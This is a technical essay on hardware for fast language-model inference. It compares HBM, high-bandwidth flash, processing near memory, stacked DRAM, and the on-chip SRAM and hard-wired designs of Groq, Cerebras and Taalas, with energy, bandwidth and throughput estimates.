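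The cost of memory also rises with speed, because buying more HBM bandwidth means buying more capacity. The 46,250 chips needed for a million-fold speed-up would have 4.4 million GB of memory, enough for more than 6,600 copies of DeepSeek-V3. The buyer would have to pay for all of it to run a single copy at that speed.

### One multiplier for every weight

A machine that never fetched its weights would avoid this expense. In a reply to *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an engineer who works on AI chips proposed giving each weight its own multiplier, just as each synapse has its own physical connection. The engineer calculated that an H100 has 563,818 multipliers, so a machine for a model of 175 billion weights would need 310,384 times as much silicon as an H100. The engineer estimated that the brain's circuits run at 1 to 2 kHz, so at the H100's clock speed the machine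 would run one to two million times faster than the brain.

The silicon estimate is probably about half what it should be. An H100's rating of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second includes multiplications and additions as separate operations, so the chip has only about 282,000 units that do both. The machine would then need as many of these units as about 620,000 H100s contain. But much of an H100's area holds caches and control circuits that such a machine could leave out.

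Erdil replied that the speed of light would limit such a large machine. With 10¹⁵ multipliers, roughly one per synapse, the silicon would cover about 2 square kilometres. Light takes about 3 microseconds to travel a kilometre, so a single clock for the whole machine could tick at most 300,000 times a second. That is 300 times the brain's 1 kHz, far short of a million times. Erdil added that the layers have to run in order, which would take many ticks.

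The engineer answered that the machine would use separate chips, perhaps 10,000 of them, each with its own fast clock, instead of one chip with one clock. Groups of chips would calculate one layer at a time and pass the results on through optical fibres. This removes the 300,000-tick limit, but as Erdil pointed out, each token still has to wait for signals to cross the machine. Each of the 10,000 chips would also have to be 31 times the size of an H100 to provide the total amount of silicon that the engineer had calculated.

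The engineer took as a test case a person who reacts in 300 milliseconds, and assumed that the brain's signals pass through 187 layers of neurons in that time. If each layer took a machine ten clock ticks and the signals also had to cross a metre of fibre, the machine would need a 6.25 GHz clock to react a million times faster than the person. At the H100's 1.755 GHz, it would react about 280,000 times faster.

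A language model would do worse because it has more steps in sequence. GPT-3, which also has 175 billion weights, has 96 layers with four multiplications each, or 384 steps per token. At ten ticks per step and 1.755 GHz, the arithmetic takes 2.2 microseconds. If 310,384 chips of 1,000 square millimetres lie flat, the chips for each step fill a square 90 centimetres across, which light crosses in 3 nanoseconds. The 384 crossings add 1.2 microseconds. The machine would produce about 300,000 tokens per second, or 60,000 times the baseline.

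This estimate is optimistic, since ten clock ticks is very little time to add up thousands of products and light rarely travels in a straight line. Stacking the chips would shorten the distances but make cooling harder. Even so, the result is far above Erdil's 300-fold and far below a million-fold. Most of the remaining time goes into arithmetic, so a faster clock or fewer layers would speed up such a machine more than making it smaller.

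The engineer didn't expect anyone to build it, because the same silicon and power would earn more in slower systems that share their hardware. With a single stream of text, only one of the 384 groups of multipliers would be working at any moment. To keep them all busy, the owner would have to run 384 streams at once, each at a different step.

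## Moving memory closer to the processor

Designers can shorten the path between memory and arithmetic without giving up ordinary chips. Shorter paths save energy and leave room for more connections. A machine with a separate multiplier for every weight is the extreme form of this approach.

### How much energy it takes to move data

To send a bit along a wire, a circuit has to charge the wire:

energy per bit = ½ × C × V²

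V is the voltage and C is the capacitance, the charge the wire holds per volt. Capacitance is proportional to length, so a wire twice as long takes twice the energy. Long wires also need extra circuits to keep the signal readable. Lee and Bruck (2026), in *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation*, therefore model energy as proportional to length raised to a power between 1 and 3.

Lee and Bruck collected most of the figures below from earlier work by the engineer Mark Horowitz and by Google. The figure for DRAM bonded to the processor comes from *A Full-Stack Performance Evaluation Infrastructure for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Accelerators* (2026).

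| Operation | Energy |
|---|---|
| One 32-bit arithmetic operation, 45 nm chip | up to 3.7 pJ |
| One 32-bit arithmetic operation, 7 nm chip | up to 1.3 pJ |
| Reading 64 bits from an on-chip cache, 45 nm chip | 10–100 pJ |
| Reading 64 bits from DRAM bonded on top of the processor | 42–56 pJ |
| Reading 64 bits from HBM | 250–450 pJ |
| Reading 64 bits from an ordinary memory module | about 1,300 pJ |

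*1 pJ (picojoule) is a trillionth of a joule.*

Moving from 45 to 7 nanometre chip manufacturing cut the energy used for arithmetic by almost two thirds, but reading from an ordinary memory module took as much energy as before.

In *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*, Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured the memory power of three NVIDIA H200s. The memory drew up to 248 watts per GPU on average, or 35% of the GPU's power budget, while delivering about 4.5 TB/s. This works out to roughly 6.9 pJ per bit.

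At this rate, fetching one 16-bit weight takes about 110 pJ. Yu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing High Bandwidth Flash for LLM Serving*, put a 16-bit multiplication and addition at 0.38 pJ on a recent chip. A single stream therefore uses nearly 300 times as much energy to fetch a weight as to compute with it. A large batch spreads the energy of each fetch across many requests.

Running DeepSeek-V3 a thousand times faster than a person requires 185 TB/s of memory bandwidth, and the HBM alone would use about 10 kilowatts of power. At a million times human speed, HBM would use 10 megawatts, while bonded DRAM would use 1 to 1.3 megawatts.

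Sending data between separate chips takes more energy still, but how much more is uncertain. *The xPU-athalon* (2026) compared two linked H100s with the Cerebras CS-3, a wafer-sized processor. Over 161 millimetres, the wafer used 34,454 times less energy per byte. That ratio can't be right for an H100 link at full speed. Two H100s drawing 700 watts each and exchanging 450 GB/s use about 3,100 pJ per byte, so the wafer would have to use only 0.09 pJ per byte, far too little to charge 161 millimetres of wire. The test probably used small or slow transfers, in which the GPUs' fixed overheads use more energy than the wires.

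### How HBM works

An HBM stack consists of up to 16 DRAM dies on top of a base die, which connects to the processor. Vertical wires called through-silicon vias run through the dies. To read data, the memory controller opens a row, which copies the contents of thousands of cells into a line of amplifiers. It then reads the parts it needs and closes the row.

Each of these operations is slow, so HBM does many at once. Memory dies are divided into banks, blocks of cells that can work at the same time. According to Tom's Hardware, an HBM4 die has 256 banks, while a die of DDR5, the ordinary memory in PCs and servers, has 32. An HBM3E die can supply 256 GB/s and a DDR5 die about 8 GB/s.

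The processor has to receive all this data through connections along its edge. Bandwidth therefore grows with a chip's perimeter, not its area, as Adiletta, Wei and Brooks (2026) point out in *RPU*. A square chip twice as wide has four times the space for arithmetic but only twice the edge length.

The next table gives the largest values for each generation, mostly from Ma and Patterson. The figures for HBM4E come from HotHardware's *SK Hynix Fires Back In The AI Memory Race*. The last column is capacity divided by bandwidth.

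| Generation | Year | Speed per pin | Pins | Bandwidth per stack | Capacity per stack | Time to read a full stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 1 Gbit/s | 1,024 | 128 GB/s | 4 GiB | 34 ms |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 2.4 Gbit/s | 1,024 | 307 GB/s | 8 GiB | 28 ms |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 3.6 Gbit/s | 1,024 | 461 GB/s | 24 GiB | 56 ms |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 6.4 Gbit/s | 1,024 | 819 GB/s | 24 GiB | 31 ms |
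| HBM3E | 2023 | 9.8 Gbit/s | 1,024 | 1,254 GB/s | 48 GiB | 41 ms |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 8 Gbit/s | 2,048 | 2,048 GB/s | 64 GiB | 34 ms |
| HBM4E | samples in 2026 | 16 Gbit/s | 2,048 | 4,096 GB/s | 48 GB with 12 layers | 12 ms |

Bandwidth and capacity both grew 16-fold from the first HBM to HBM4, so reading a full stack takes as long now as it did in 2013. A dense model that fills its memory could generate about 30 tokens per second with either generation. Extra HBM bandwidth therefore comes with capacity that a single fast stream of tokens doesn't need.

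HBM4E would be the first generation to change this ratio much. TrendForce's *SK hynix Ships 12-High HBM4E Samples, Boosts Bandwidth to 16Gbps* (2026) reports that Samsung delivered its first samples in May and SK hynix in June. An industry official quoted in *SK hynix Ships HBM4E Samples to Fuel AI Race* (2026) said neither company had announced volume production by then.

### Height and heat

An HBM4 stack can be at most 775 micrometres tall, the thickness of a standard logic wafer. Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding HBM5 as AI memory hits 775-micron ceiling* explains that the cooling plate lies across both the processor and the memory, so a taller stack would stick out above the processor. Adding layers therefore requires thinner dies and narrower gaps between them. SK hynix's 16-layer HBM4, which customers were still testing in August 2026, has dies about 50 micrometres thick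 and gaps half as wide as those in the 12-layer version.

Thinner dies also make cooling harder, because more of the stack is oxide, which conducts heat poorly. By SK hynix's figures, the heat burden grows 2.2-fold over several generations. Hybrid bonding would remove the gaps between dies by joining their copper contacts directly, but SK hynix doesn't expect to use it before HBM5. The industry is also discussing raising the height limit for 20-layer stacks to between 825 and 900 micrometres.

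More bandwidth means more heat unless each bit takes less energy. Using a power model built from their measurements, Olgun and colleagues predict that HBM4 at 8 Gbit/s per pin uses almost exactly as much energy per bit as HBM3E at 6.4 Gbit/s. SK hynix says that HBM4E is over 20% more efficient than HBM4 and has 17% lower thermal resistance. Even so, doubling the speed per pin would raise a stack's power by 60% to 70%, so the stack would run hotter at full speed.

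Standard tests can also understate the heat. Olgun and colleagues found that power depends on the data, because a wire uses energy when it switches between 0 and 1. They designed a pattern of reads that drew an average of 24% more power than the most demanding standard test, and up to 35% more. A designer who relied on the standard test could provide too little cooling.

### Price and shortage

HBM needs about three times as much wafer area as DDR5 for the same capacity, according to the Micron presentation that Tom's Hardware covered. The extra banks, wiring and vertical connections take up space, and the ratio grows with each generation. HBM sells for about five times as much per bit.

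When a manufacturer switches a wafer from DDR5 to HBM, it gives up three gigabytes of ordinary memory for every gigabyte of HBM it gains. This contributed to the 2026 memory shortage. Contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose by 90% to 95% in the first quarter, 58% to 63% in the second and 13% to 18% in the third, a roughly 3.5-fold increase overall. Tom's Hardware attributes the slower price increases to buyers who couldn't pass on higher prices, not to better supply.

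Demand for HBM has grown much faster than the bandwidth of a single stack. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the total HBM bandwidth shipped in AI chips grows by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 each year.

HBM was already becoming more expensive before the shortage. Ma and Patterson report that its prices per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth rose 35% from 2023 to 2025, while those of DDR4, an older type of ordinary memory, fell by about half from 2022 to 2025. They expect the prices of HBM and ordinary memory to keep diverging in the long run, despite the surge of 2026.

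NVIDIA may use shorter memory stacks. Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia* that Samsung and SK Hynix aim to start volume shipments of eight-layer HBM4 in the second quarter of 2027, while NVIDIA reconsiders the memory for its Rubin Ultra processors. In the HBM design that Adiletta and colleagues analysed, four layers supply the full bandwidth and further layers only add capacity, so an eight-layer stack could be as fast as a taller one.

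### Stacks with less capacity

Adiletta and colleagues propose going much further in this direction, with a memory that keeps the structure of HBM but removes most of the cells. One version has 768 MB and 256 GB/s per stack, so reading all of it takes 3 milliseconds instead of 30 to 40.

Smaller memory dies would also save energy because their wires are shorter. When HBM reads long runs of data, about 74% of the energy goes into moving bits through the stack's own wires, at an estimated 0.2 pJ per bit per millimetre. Shorter wires would cut the total from 3.44 to 1.45 pJ per bit. (Both figures are well below the 6.9 pJ per bit that Olgun and colleagues measured, probably because theirs includes refresh and standby power.) Each gigabyte would cost 1.8 times as much, but a buyer would get about five times as much bandwidth per dollar.

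To connect so many memory stacks, the RPU design replaces one large processor with many small ones. Together, the small processors have about 600 millimetres of edge for connecting memory, compared with 60 on an H100 of the same total area. In simulations of Llama 3 405B, the RPU had up to 45 times lower latency than H100s using the same power.

Some of that gain comes from a weak baseline. Adiletta and colleagues found that their H100s used only 32% of the available memory bandwidth during decode, whereas Siavashi and colleagues' results imply about 79% for a smaller model on one card. The simulated machine also depends on memory that nobody sold when Adiletta and colleagues wrote their paper. At 8 bits per weight, Llama 3 405B would fill 527 of the small stacks, so the design needs very fast links. Its processors start on the data they already have while the rest arrives.

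### High-bandwidth flash

Ma and Patterson recommend three changes to memory: high-bandwidth flash, processing near memory, and stacking memory on logic. High-bandwidth flash (HBF) increases capacity instead of reducing it. It is a stack of flash dies, the kind of memory used in solid-state drives, with a wide connection like HBM's. Ma and Patterson give these rough figures:

| | Capacity | Read bandwidth | Power | Read delay | Smallest read |
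|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBF stack | 512 GB | 1,638 GB/s | under 80 W | several µs | 4,096 bytes |
| HBM4 stack | 48 GB | 1,638 GB/s | 40 W | 10–100 ns | 32 bytes |
| DDR5 module | 64 GB | 51 GB/s | 12 W | 10–100 ns | 64 bytes |

HBF reaches this bandwidth by reading many pages at once. *FLINT* (Oliveira, Tavakkol and colleagues, 2026) describes a stack of 16 dies with 32 independent sections each. Every section can read a 4 KB page in one to two microseconds, so the stack delivers 2 MB at a time. The controller has to request each 2 MB before the processor needs it. This is easy when the weights are read in a fixed order, but harder with a mixture-of-experts model, which chooses its experts only as it runs.

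Reading a full 512 GB stack takes 0.31 seconds, so a dense model that filled it would generate only about three tokens per second. HBF therefore suits models that use a small part of their weights for each token.

Flash is also slow to rewrite. Writing a page takes about 50 microseconds, and the controller must first erase the whole block of 1,024 pages, which takes 3 milliseconds. Each erasure wears down the cells. Ma and Patterson would therefore use HBF for weights and for texts that rarely change, and keep the KV cache in HBM.

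Even a stack that only stores weights needs some rewriting, because reading one page slightly disturbs the others in its block. Oliveira and colleagues estimate that a block needs refreshing after 100,000 to a million reads. At full speed, that would be every 30 seconds to five minutes. If the cells survive 100,000 erasures, as Yu and colleagues assume, a stack in constant use would wear out in five weeks to a year. Real systems would read more slowly on average, but wear could still be a serious problem.

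FLINT gives each die a spare section so that refreshing doesn't hold up reads. The controller copies a worn block into the spare section while the other sections serve reads. In simulations by Oliveira and colleagues, most of whom work for Huawei, this design generated 2.2 times as many tokens per second as GPUs with only HBM. It also needed just under a third as many GPUs to produce a token every 50 milliseconds. That rate is 20 tokens per second, well below the 50 to 80 of ordinary service in 2026.

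Yu and colleagues also put part of the KV cache in HBF. They simulated agents using GLM-5.2, a large mixture-of-experts model, on 16 B200s. Adding eight HBF stacks to each GPU cut the time for the whole workload from 7,959 to 3,531 seconds because the server could keep old caches instead of recomputing them. However, each stream became slower, with the time per output token rising from 161 to 182 milliseconds.

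Storing caches in flash also causes much more wear than storing weights alone. In a test with a smaller model, the flash had an estimated write lifetime of 0.99 years. This rose to 13.63 years when the scheduler favoured requests whose caches were already on the GPU and left 10% of the memory free.

OXMIQ Labs is more sceptical of HBF. Tom's Hardware's *High Bandwidth Flash promises massive bandwidth and capacity* describes the company's model of a 72-GPU rack running Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights. In the model, replacing HBM with HBF at equal cost and power raised capacity from 20.7 to 294.9 TB but lowered bandwidth from 1,584 to 922 TB/s.

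OXMIQ calculates that each GPU could then hold its own copy of the model, giving 72 copies instead of nine. But a copy on one GPU would have 12.8 TB/s of bandwidth, while a copy spread over eight GPUs with HBM has 176 TB/s. Nine copies also seems low for the GPUs with HBM. At 4 bits per weight, Kimi K2 takes up about 500 GB, which would fit on two GPUs with 288 GB each, although that leaves little room for KV caches.

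### Processing in memory and near memory

Processing in memory (PIM) puts small processors on the DRAM die itself, right beside the banks. Processing near memory (PNM) keeps the processor on a separate die close by. Many papers call both of them PIM, but Ma and Patterson separate them because they have different drawbacks:

| | Processing in memory | Processing near memory |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth per watt, compared with ordinary memory | 5–10 times | 2–5 times |
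| Data that one processor can reach | 32–64 MB | 16–32 GB |
| Processor circuits | Slower and less efficient, because a DRAM factory makes them | Normal |
| Memory density | Lower, because processors take up space | Unchanged |

For data centres, Ma and Patterson favour processing-near-memory (PNM) over processing-in-memory (PIM), mainly because it makes the software simpler. To run Llama 3 70B with 16-bit weights, a programmer would have to divide it into 2,200 to 4,400 pieces for PIM but only five to nine for PNM. PIM processors must also run on very little power, because DRAM tolerates heat poorly. They think PIM could still work in phones, which run smaller models for one user.

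Supporters of PIM reply that the main operation in decode is easy to divide. *Sieve* (2026) describes how the hardware sends the same vector to every bank and each bank multiplies it by its own part of the matrix, so the large matrix never leaves the memory. By this account, the bandwidth inside a memory chip can be ten times what its external connections allow. But Patel and Singh put the internal bandwidth of existing designs at around 5 TB/s, about the same as a GPU gets from HBM3E.

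*TokenStack* (2026) accepts part of the criticism. It finds that only the KV caches of active requests, about 24% of the data in a busy server's HBM, benefit from PIM, so putting processors in every layer wastes space on the rest. The banks also have to switch between PIM and normal reading at every step, which causes delays. *TokenStack* proposes distributing the processors unevenly across the layers.

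The 24% figure applies to servers with many users, where the GPU can reuse each weight across a whole batch. With a single stream, the weights have the same low arithmetic intensity as the cache, so PIM could help with nearly all the data. The case for PIM is therefore stronger for one very fast AI than for the services companies sell today.

Evidence from real PIM chips is mixed. The French company UPMEM claimed that its chips cut the energy of a 64-bit operation from 3,010 to 170 pJ. Lee and Bruck, one of whom works for SK hynix, cite this claim in support of PIM. But they also cite tests on UPMEM hardware in which some database operations used only 11% to 20% less energy and others used 58% more.

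*Sangam* (2025) moves the processors to a separate small die, which avoids building logic in a DRAM factory. By Ma and Patterson's definition, this makes it processing near memory (PNM). In simulations, it used about a tenth of a GPU's energy or less in all but one of the tested settings. Reading the memory took 1.74 of each chip's 1.92 watts, so more efficient arithmetic would save little power.

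### Stacking memory on logic

Placing DRAM directly on top of the processor lets the connections cover the whole surface instead of only the limited edge. Ma and Patterson describe two versions. The simpler one puts arithmetic circuits into the base die of an HBM stack. Bandwidth stays the same, but the shorter path cuts power by a factor of two to three.

The other version uses a new, much wider connection. With hybrid bonding, copper contacts can be 3 micrometres apart, which allows about 110,000 per square millimetre, over 50 times the number of data pins on an entire HBM4 stack. According to *A Full-Stack Performance Evaluation Infrastructure*, a read uses 0.66 to 0.88 pJ per bit, 77% to 83% less than with HBM.

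Cooling is harder, because heat from the processor has to pass through or around the memory. *DeepStack* (2026) searched for designs in simulation and rejected those that would overheat. Its highest-throughput designs stayed below 0.8 watts per square millimetre, or 640 watts for a die of 8 square centimetres. The 3D-DRAM that Davies and colleagues modelled delivers 30 TB/s, which would take 160 to 210 watts at the energy use given above. That leaves a reasonable amount of power for arithmetic, and Ma and Patterson suggest running the logic slowly anyway, because decode needs so little arithmetic.

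Another way to remove heat is to turn the memory on its side. *Upright DRAM on Logic* (2026) proposes connecting cubes of DRAM to the processor by their edges. Heat could then rise through the silicon of each die instead of crossing the oxide between dies.

Stacking doesn't remove the delays between chips, which is why 3D-DRAM only doubled the speed of Llama 3 405B in LIMINAL. Stacking helps more if it lets designers use fewer chips, but the modelled 3D-DRAM holds an eighth as much as a Rubin GPU's memory.

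### Cheaper memory and less arithmetic

Some designers accept lower bandwidth in return for cheap memory capacity. They argue that GPU buyers pay for arithmetic that only operators with thousands of simultaneous users can use. Skymizer sells the HTX-301, an accelerator based on this argument. It uses ordinary DDR5 and an old 28-nanometre manufacturing process, so it doesn't depend on HBM or the most advanced chip factories.

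Skymizer's figures indicate that a card with eight of these chips can hold DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, for about $19,000. A $28,000 server with 16 chips serves two users at 20.3 tokens per second each, while the smallest suitable GPU server costs about $350,000. Skymizer puts the cost per million tokens at $12, compared with $21 for the GPU server, but a GPU server running full batches would cost far less per token. The chip also depends on ordinary memory, whose price rose steeply in 2026.

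The HTX-301 makes a large model affordable for a small office, at about four times the human baseline of five tokens per second.

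## Keeping the whole model on the chip

HBM, bonded DRAM and flash all sit outside the processor chip, so the processor has to fetch the weights again for every token. Some designers avoid this by keeping the weights on the processor chip. The simplest way is to store them in SRAM, which leaves the rest of the computer much as it was. More radical designs build the weights into the circuits, so the weights never move.

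### Plenty of bandwidth, little room

Groq and Cerebras, two start-ups about ten years old, make processors that use SRAM as their main memory. Groq's language processing unit (LPU) is a chip of ordinary size. Cerebras makes each processor from an entire silicon wafer, the disc that other manufacturers cut into dozens of chips. The table compares their current products with a Rubin GPU. The LPU figures come from NVIDIA, which now sells Groq's chips, and the wafer figures come from Futurum's *Cerebras CS-4 Makes the Rack the New Chip* (2026).

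| Processor | Memory | Bandwidth | Time to read it all | Number needed to hold DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin GPU | 288 GB of HBM | 19.2 TB/s | 15 ms | 3 |
| Groq 3 LPU | 0.5 GB of SRAM | 150 TB/s | 3.3 µs | 1,342 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 Turbo | 44 GB of SRAM | 43,200 TB/s | 1 µs | 16 |

The SRAM processors can read their whole memory thousands of times faster than the GPU can, but they hold far less. DeepSeek-V3's weights take up 671 GB at 8 bits each. Holding them would require over 1,300 chips, even with 512 MB per chip, and would leave no room for KV caches. Storing the weights in 4 bits would halve the number of chips.

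Newer factories won't fit much more memory on a chip, because SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking. 虎嗅网's *Cerebras上市市值600亿美元，晶圆级芯片对赌蒸馏速度* (2026), a profile of Cerebras on a Chinese business site, reports no gain in density between 5 and 3 nanometre manufacturing. According to SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras’s Next Generation CS-4*, Cerebras's latest wafer instead runs the previous design at twice the clock speed, and it still holds 44 GB.

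Together, 1,342 LPUs could read about 201,000 TB per second, more than DeepSeek-V3 would need to run a million times faster than a person. The model would still run far slower than that, because the chips would have to exchange results several times per layer.

### Groq: timing every transfer in advance

Before two GPUs exchange data, they have to confirm that it is ready, and the data may then have to wait for a free link. The Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 LPUs, avoids both delays. Before the model runs, a compiler works out the exact clock cycles on which each piece of data will leave one chip and reach another. It can do this because an LPU has no caches or other parts whose timing varies, and circuits cancel the small differences between the chips' clocks. A chip can therefore send a result as soon as it is ready, and the receiving chip can use it on arrival. The chips also process data in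 320-byte pieces, so they can send the start of a result while they compute the rest.

NVIDIA reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested this rack with Gemma 4 31B, a model that uses all 31 billion of its weights for every token. The rack generated 3,382 tokens per second with a text of 10,000 tokens and 3,431 with a text of 100,000, so the longer KV cache made no noticeable difference.

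NVIDIA describes this as four times the speed of the nearest competitor. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* points out that the comparison is uneven. NVIDIA's figure came from a private system before launch, while its rivals' came from public services, which were probably serving other customers at the same time.

Memory bandwidth had very little to do with the result. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes 62 GB, which the whole rack could read in 1.6 microseconds, but each token took 291 microseconds. Even if only eight of the 256 chips were reading the weights at any moment, reading them would take 52 microseconds. Nearly all of the time must have gone into exchanges, arithmetic and other delays.

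The rack was even faster on NVIDIA's own test of coding questions, generating 4,767 tokens per second. If every token took the same amount of work, the subject of the text wouldn't affect the speed, so the system probably uses speculative decoding, which works best on predictable text such as code. The two tests may also count tokens differently.

Running this fast greatly reduces throughput. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026) puts one rack's output with Gemma 4 at 11,000 tokens per second. If that is the total for all users, the rack can serve about three of them at full speed. Erdil estimates that eight H100s can produce 8,800 tokens per second with a model more than twice as large.

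A rack also has only 128 GB of SRAM, too little for the largest models. NVIDIA therefore pairs LPUs with Rubin GPUs and offers several ways to divide the work:

- The GPUs run prefill and hand the KV cache to the LPUs, which run all of decode.
- The GPUs also keep the KV cache and run the attention part of each layer during decode, and the LPUs run the feed-forward part.
- The LPUs run a small draft model, and the GPUs check its tokens.

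Splitting each layer between the two kinds of chip leaves the SRAM free for weights, but a model with 2 trillion weights would still fill about eight LPX racks at 4 bits per weight. NVIDIA projects that GPUs and LPUs together could run a model of this size at 400 tokens per second per user, with 400,000 tokens of text. At that speed, they would produce up to 35 times as many tokens per megawatt as the older GB200 racks. Nobody has published a measurement of this. The projected speed is about an eighth of Gemma's speed on a rack of its own.

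### Cerebras: one processor per wafer

Cerebras makes each processor from an uncut wafer so that data can cross it without passing through a cable or switch. Every wafer has some defects, which would ruin a processor of this size, so the designers include spare parts and route signals around the faulty ones. The processor has 56 times the area of NVIDIA's largest GPU, by 虎嗅网's figures, and about half of it is SRAM. It has 900,000 small cores, each with roughly 49 KB of memory.

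In May 2026, this hardware ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, at 981 tokens per second, according to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026). The newer CS-4 system has three of the faster wafers. Techzine's *Cerebras launches CS-4 for faster AI inference* reports that it runs the much smaller GPT-OSS-120B at more than 4,400 tokens per second.

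Chieng (2026), in *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras*, explains how the company divides a model that doesn't fit on one wafer. The example is Kimi K3, which has about 3 trillion weights in 93 layers. At 4 bits per weight, it takes up 1.5 TB, or about 16 GB per layer. Linear attention needs only a small table for each request, so two of the 69 linear layers fit on a wafer. The 24 layers with ordinary attention get a wafer each, to leave space for the KV cache:

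wafers = 35 + 24 = 59

The 59 wafers form a pipeline, which on GPUs would not speed up a single stream. This hardly matters on wafers, because even if K3 used every weight for every token, reading all 1.5 TB at the speed of a single wafer would take 35 microseconds.

Each hop between wafers takes about 2 microseconds, so a token spends about 118 microseconds on hops. That alone limits K3 to about 8,500 tokens per second, unless each pass produces several tokens. Cerebras advertises 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per second for models of this size, so other delays must take up most of the time per token. ServeTheHome (2026) reports that the next system, the CS-5, should reach 10,000 tokens per second per user in 2027. Reaching that speed with K3 would require fewer wafers, faster links or several tokens per pass.

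虎嗅网 considers the low bandwidth between wafers a serious weakness for large models. The CS-3, the CS-4's predecessor, can send only 150 GB/s off each wafer, less than a sixth of what a single NVIDIA GPU can. This makes little difference for a single stream, though, because a 14 KB vector, the size DeepSeek-V3 uses, takes 0.1 microseconds to send at that rate.

Cerebras' *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster* (2026) also advertises more than 1,000 tokens per second for models with over 10 trillion weights. Cerebras (2026) states elsewhere that this figure is an extrapolation from internal tests. At least the links between wafers would be fast enough, since such a model would fill 114 wafers at 4 bits per weight and the hops would take 228 of the 1,000 microseconds available for each token.

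Keeping the whole model on the chip takes a lot of hardware to serve a limited number of users. In Chieng's example, each wafer with an ordinary attention layer has about 28 GB left for KV caches. If K3 stores as many numbers per token as DeepSeek-V3, at one byte each, this is enough for about 190 conversations of 256,000 tokens. ServeTheHome lists the earlier wafer at about 27 kilowatts, and Cerebras delivers twice as much power to the new one, so 59 of the new wafers would draw about 3.2 megawatts.

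### Whether SRAM alone is enough

Ma and Patterson concluded that SRAM alone is insufficient. They write that Groq and Cerebras had hoped to avoid DRAM, but language models soon outgrew the chips, and both companies had to add external memory.

Large models now run from SRAM anyway. OpenAI started with a fast coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which produced 1,000 tokens per second on Cerebras wafers. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark Now Running at 1K Tokens Per Second* describes a demonstration in which the model wrote a simple game in 9 seconds, while the standard version took nearly 43. GPT-5.6 Sol's Ultrafast mode followed in August 2026, at 750 tokens per second. Er describes the same arrangement as in the K3 example, in which the weights stay on the wafers and the tokens move through them. Cerebras already sold external memory, but mainly for training.

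Customers and competitors have paid a lot for this kind of hardware. NVIDIA spent $20 billion on its deal with Groq, according to Amir's *Nvidia paid $20 billion for SRAM decode* (2026). In January 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras for $10 billion. Microsoft has also signed an agreement with Cerebras that could bring in revenue from early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Core Revenue Beats Forecasts as Microsoft Deal Could Add 2027 Sales* (2026). *Cerebras Faster Tokens Please* reports that SemiAnalysis' analysts had thought the wafer's technical weaknesses too serious until about six months earlier, but that the success of fast service tiers convinced them customers would pay for speed.

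However, the same companies also use DRAM or plan to. Each tray of eight LPUs has 4 GB of SRAM and up to 384 GB of DRAM. AMD (2026) plans to combine its GPU racks with Cerebras wafers, which would handle decode. Cerebras intends to stack DRAM on the wafers of its CS-6, which ServeTheHome calls the company's first use of DRAM. MatX, another start-up, puts the weights in SRAM and the KV cache in HBM.

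GPUs can also provide fast service without SRAM chips. OpenAI chose NVIDIA GPUs when it introduced an Ultrafast mode for GPT-6.1 Sol in the autumn, and Cerebras's shares fell 20% in a week, according to 杨's *Cerebras涨超10%，Altman称其是OpenAI的“密切合作伙伴”*. Citi analysts quoted in that report expected new models to start on a laboratory's in-house chips and move to Cerebras later. By November, Ultrafast was running partly on Cerebras hardware, and Cerebras's chief executive said that demand far exceeded capacity, according to 新浪财经's *Cerebras首席执行官：公司难以满足OpenAI Ultrafast容量要求* (2026).

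Ma and Patterson are therefore right about cost but not about feasibility. SRAM can hold the weights of a very large model if the operator buys dozens of wafers, and it makes each answer much faster. But keeping thousands of KV caches in SRAM is expensive, so most new designs keep them in DRAM. Smaller models would ease the problem. 虎嗅网 describes Cerebras's value as a bet that models with around 120 billion weights will soon match today's trillion-weight models. At 4 bits per weight, a model of that size fits on two wafers.

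### Weights wired into the silicon

Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, makes chips that can each run only one model. Its HC1 has the weights and structure of Llama 3.1 8B built into its wiring, according to mtrajan's *Inference Blindness*. The chip generates 17,000 tokens per second, or one every 59 microseconds, which is 3,400 times the human baseline of five tokens per second. But Llama 3.1 8B dates from 2024 and is far weaker than the models OpenAI runs on Cerebras wafers.

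A single transistor stores each weight and takes part in its multiplication. An ordinary multiplier needs hundreds of transistors or more, but multiplying by a fixed weight is much simpler. For example, a 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values, so a circuit could compute all 16 multiples of an input once and share them among thousands of weights. Each weight's transistor would then only have to connect to the right multiple.

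mtrajan writes that the chip has no memory of any kind, not even SRAM. That can't be true of the whole chip, because the KV cache changes with every token and has to be in something the chip can rewrite. Long texts therefore need extra memory on a hard-wired chip too.

The essay also says Taalas achieved a 100-fold speed-up, but its figure of 230 tokens per second for an H200 implies a 74-fold one. Better software narrows the gap further. Taneja and colleagues ran the same model at about 366 tokens per second on one H200 and about 700 on eight, so the HC1 is 46 times as fast as one well-programmed GPU and 24 times as fast as eight.

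Larger models would need several chips. At 8 billion weights per chip, Llama 3 70B would need nine chips and DeepSeek-V3 would need 84. The HC1 spends about 1.8 microseconds on each of its model's 32 layers. If Llama 3 70B's wider layers took no longer, its 80 layers would take 147 microseconds. With another 2 microseconds for each link between chips, the nine chips would generate about 6,000 tokens per second. Most of the slowdown would come from the extra layers, because the chips would have no weights to fetch from memory.

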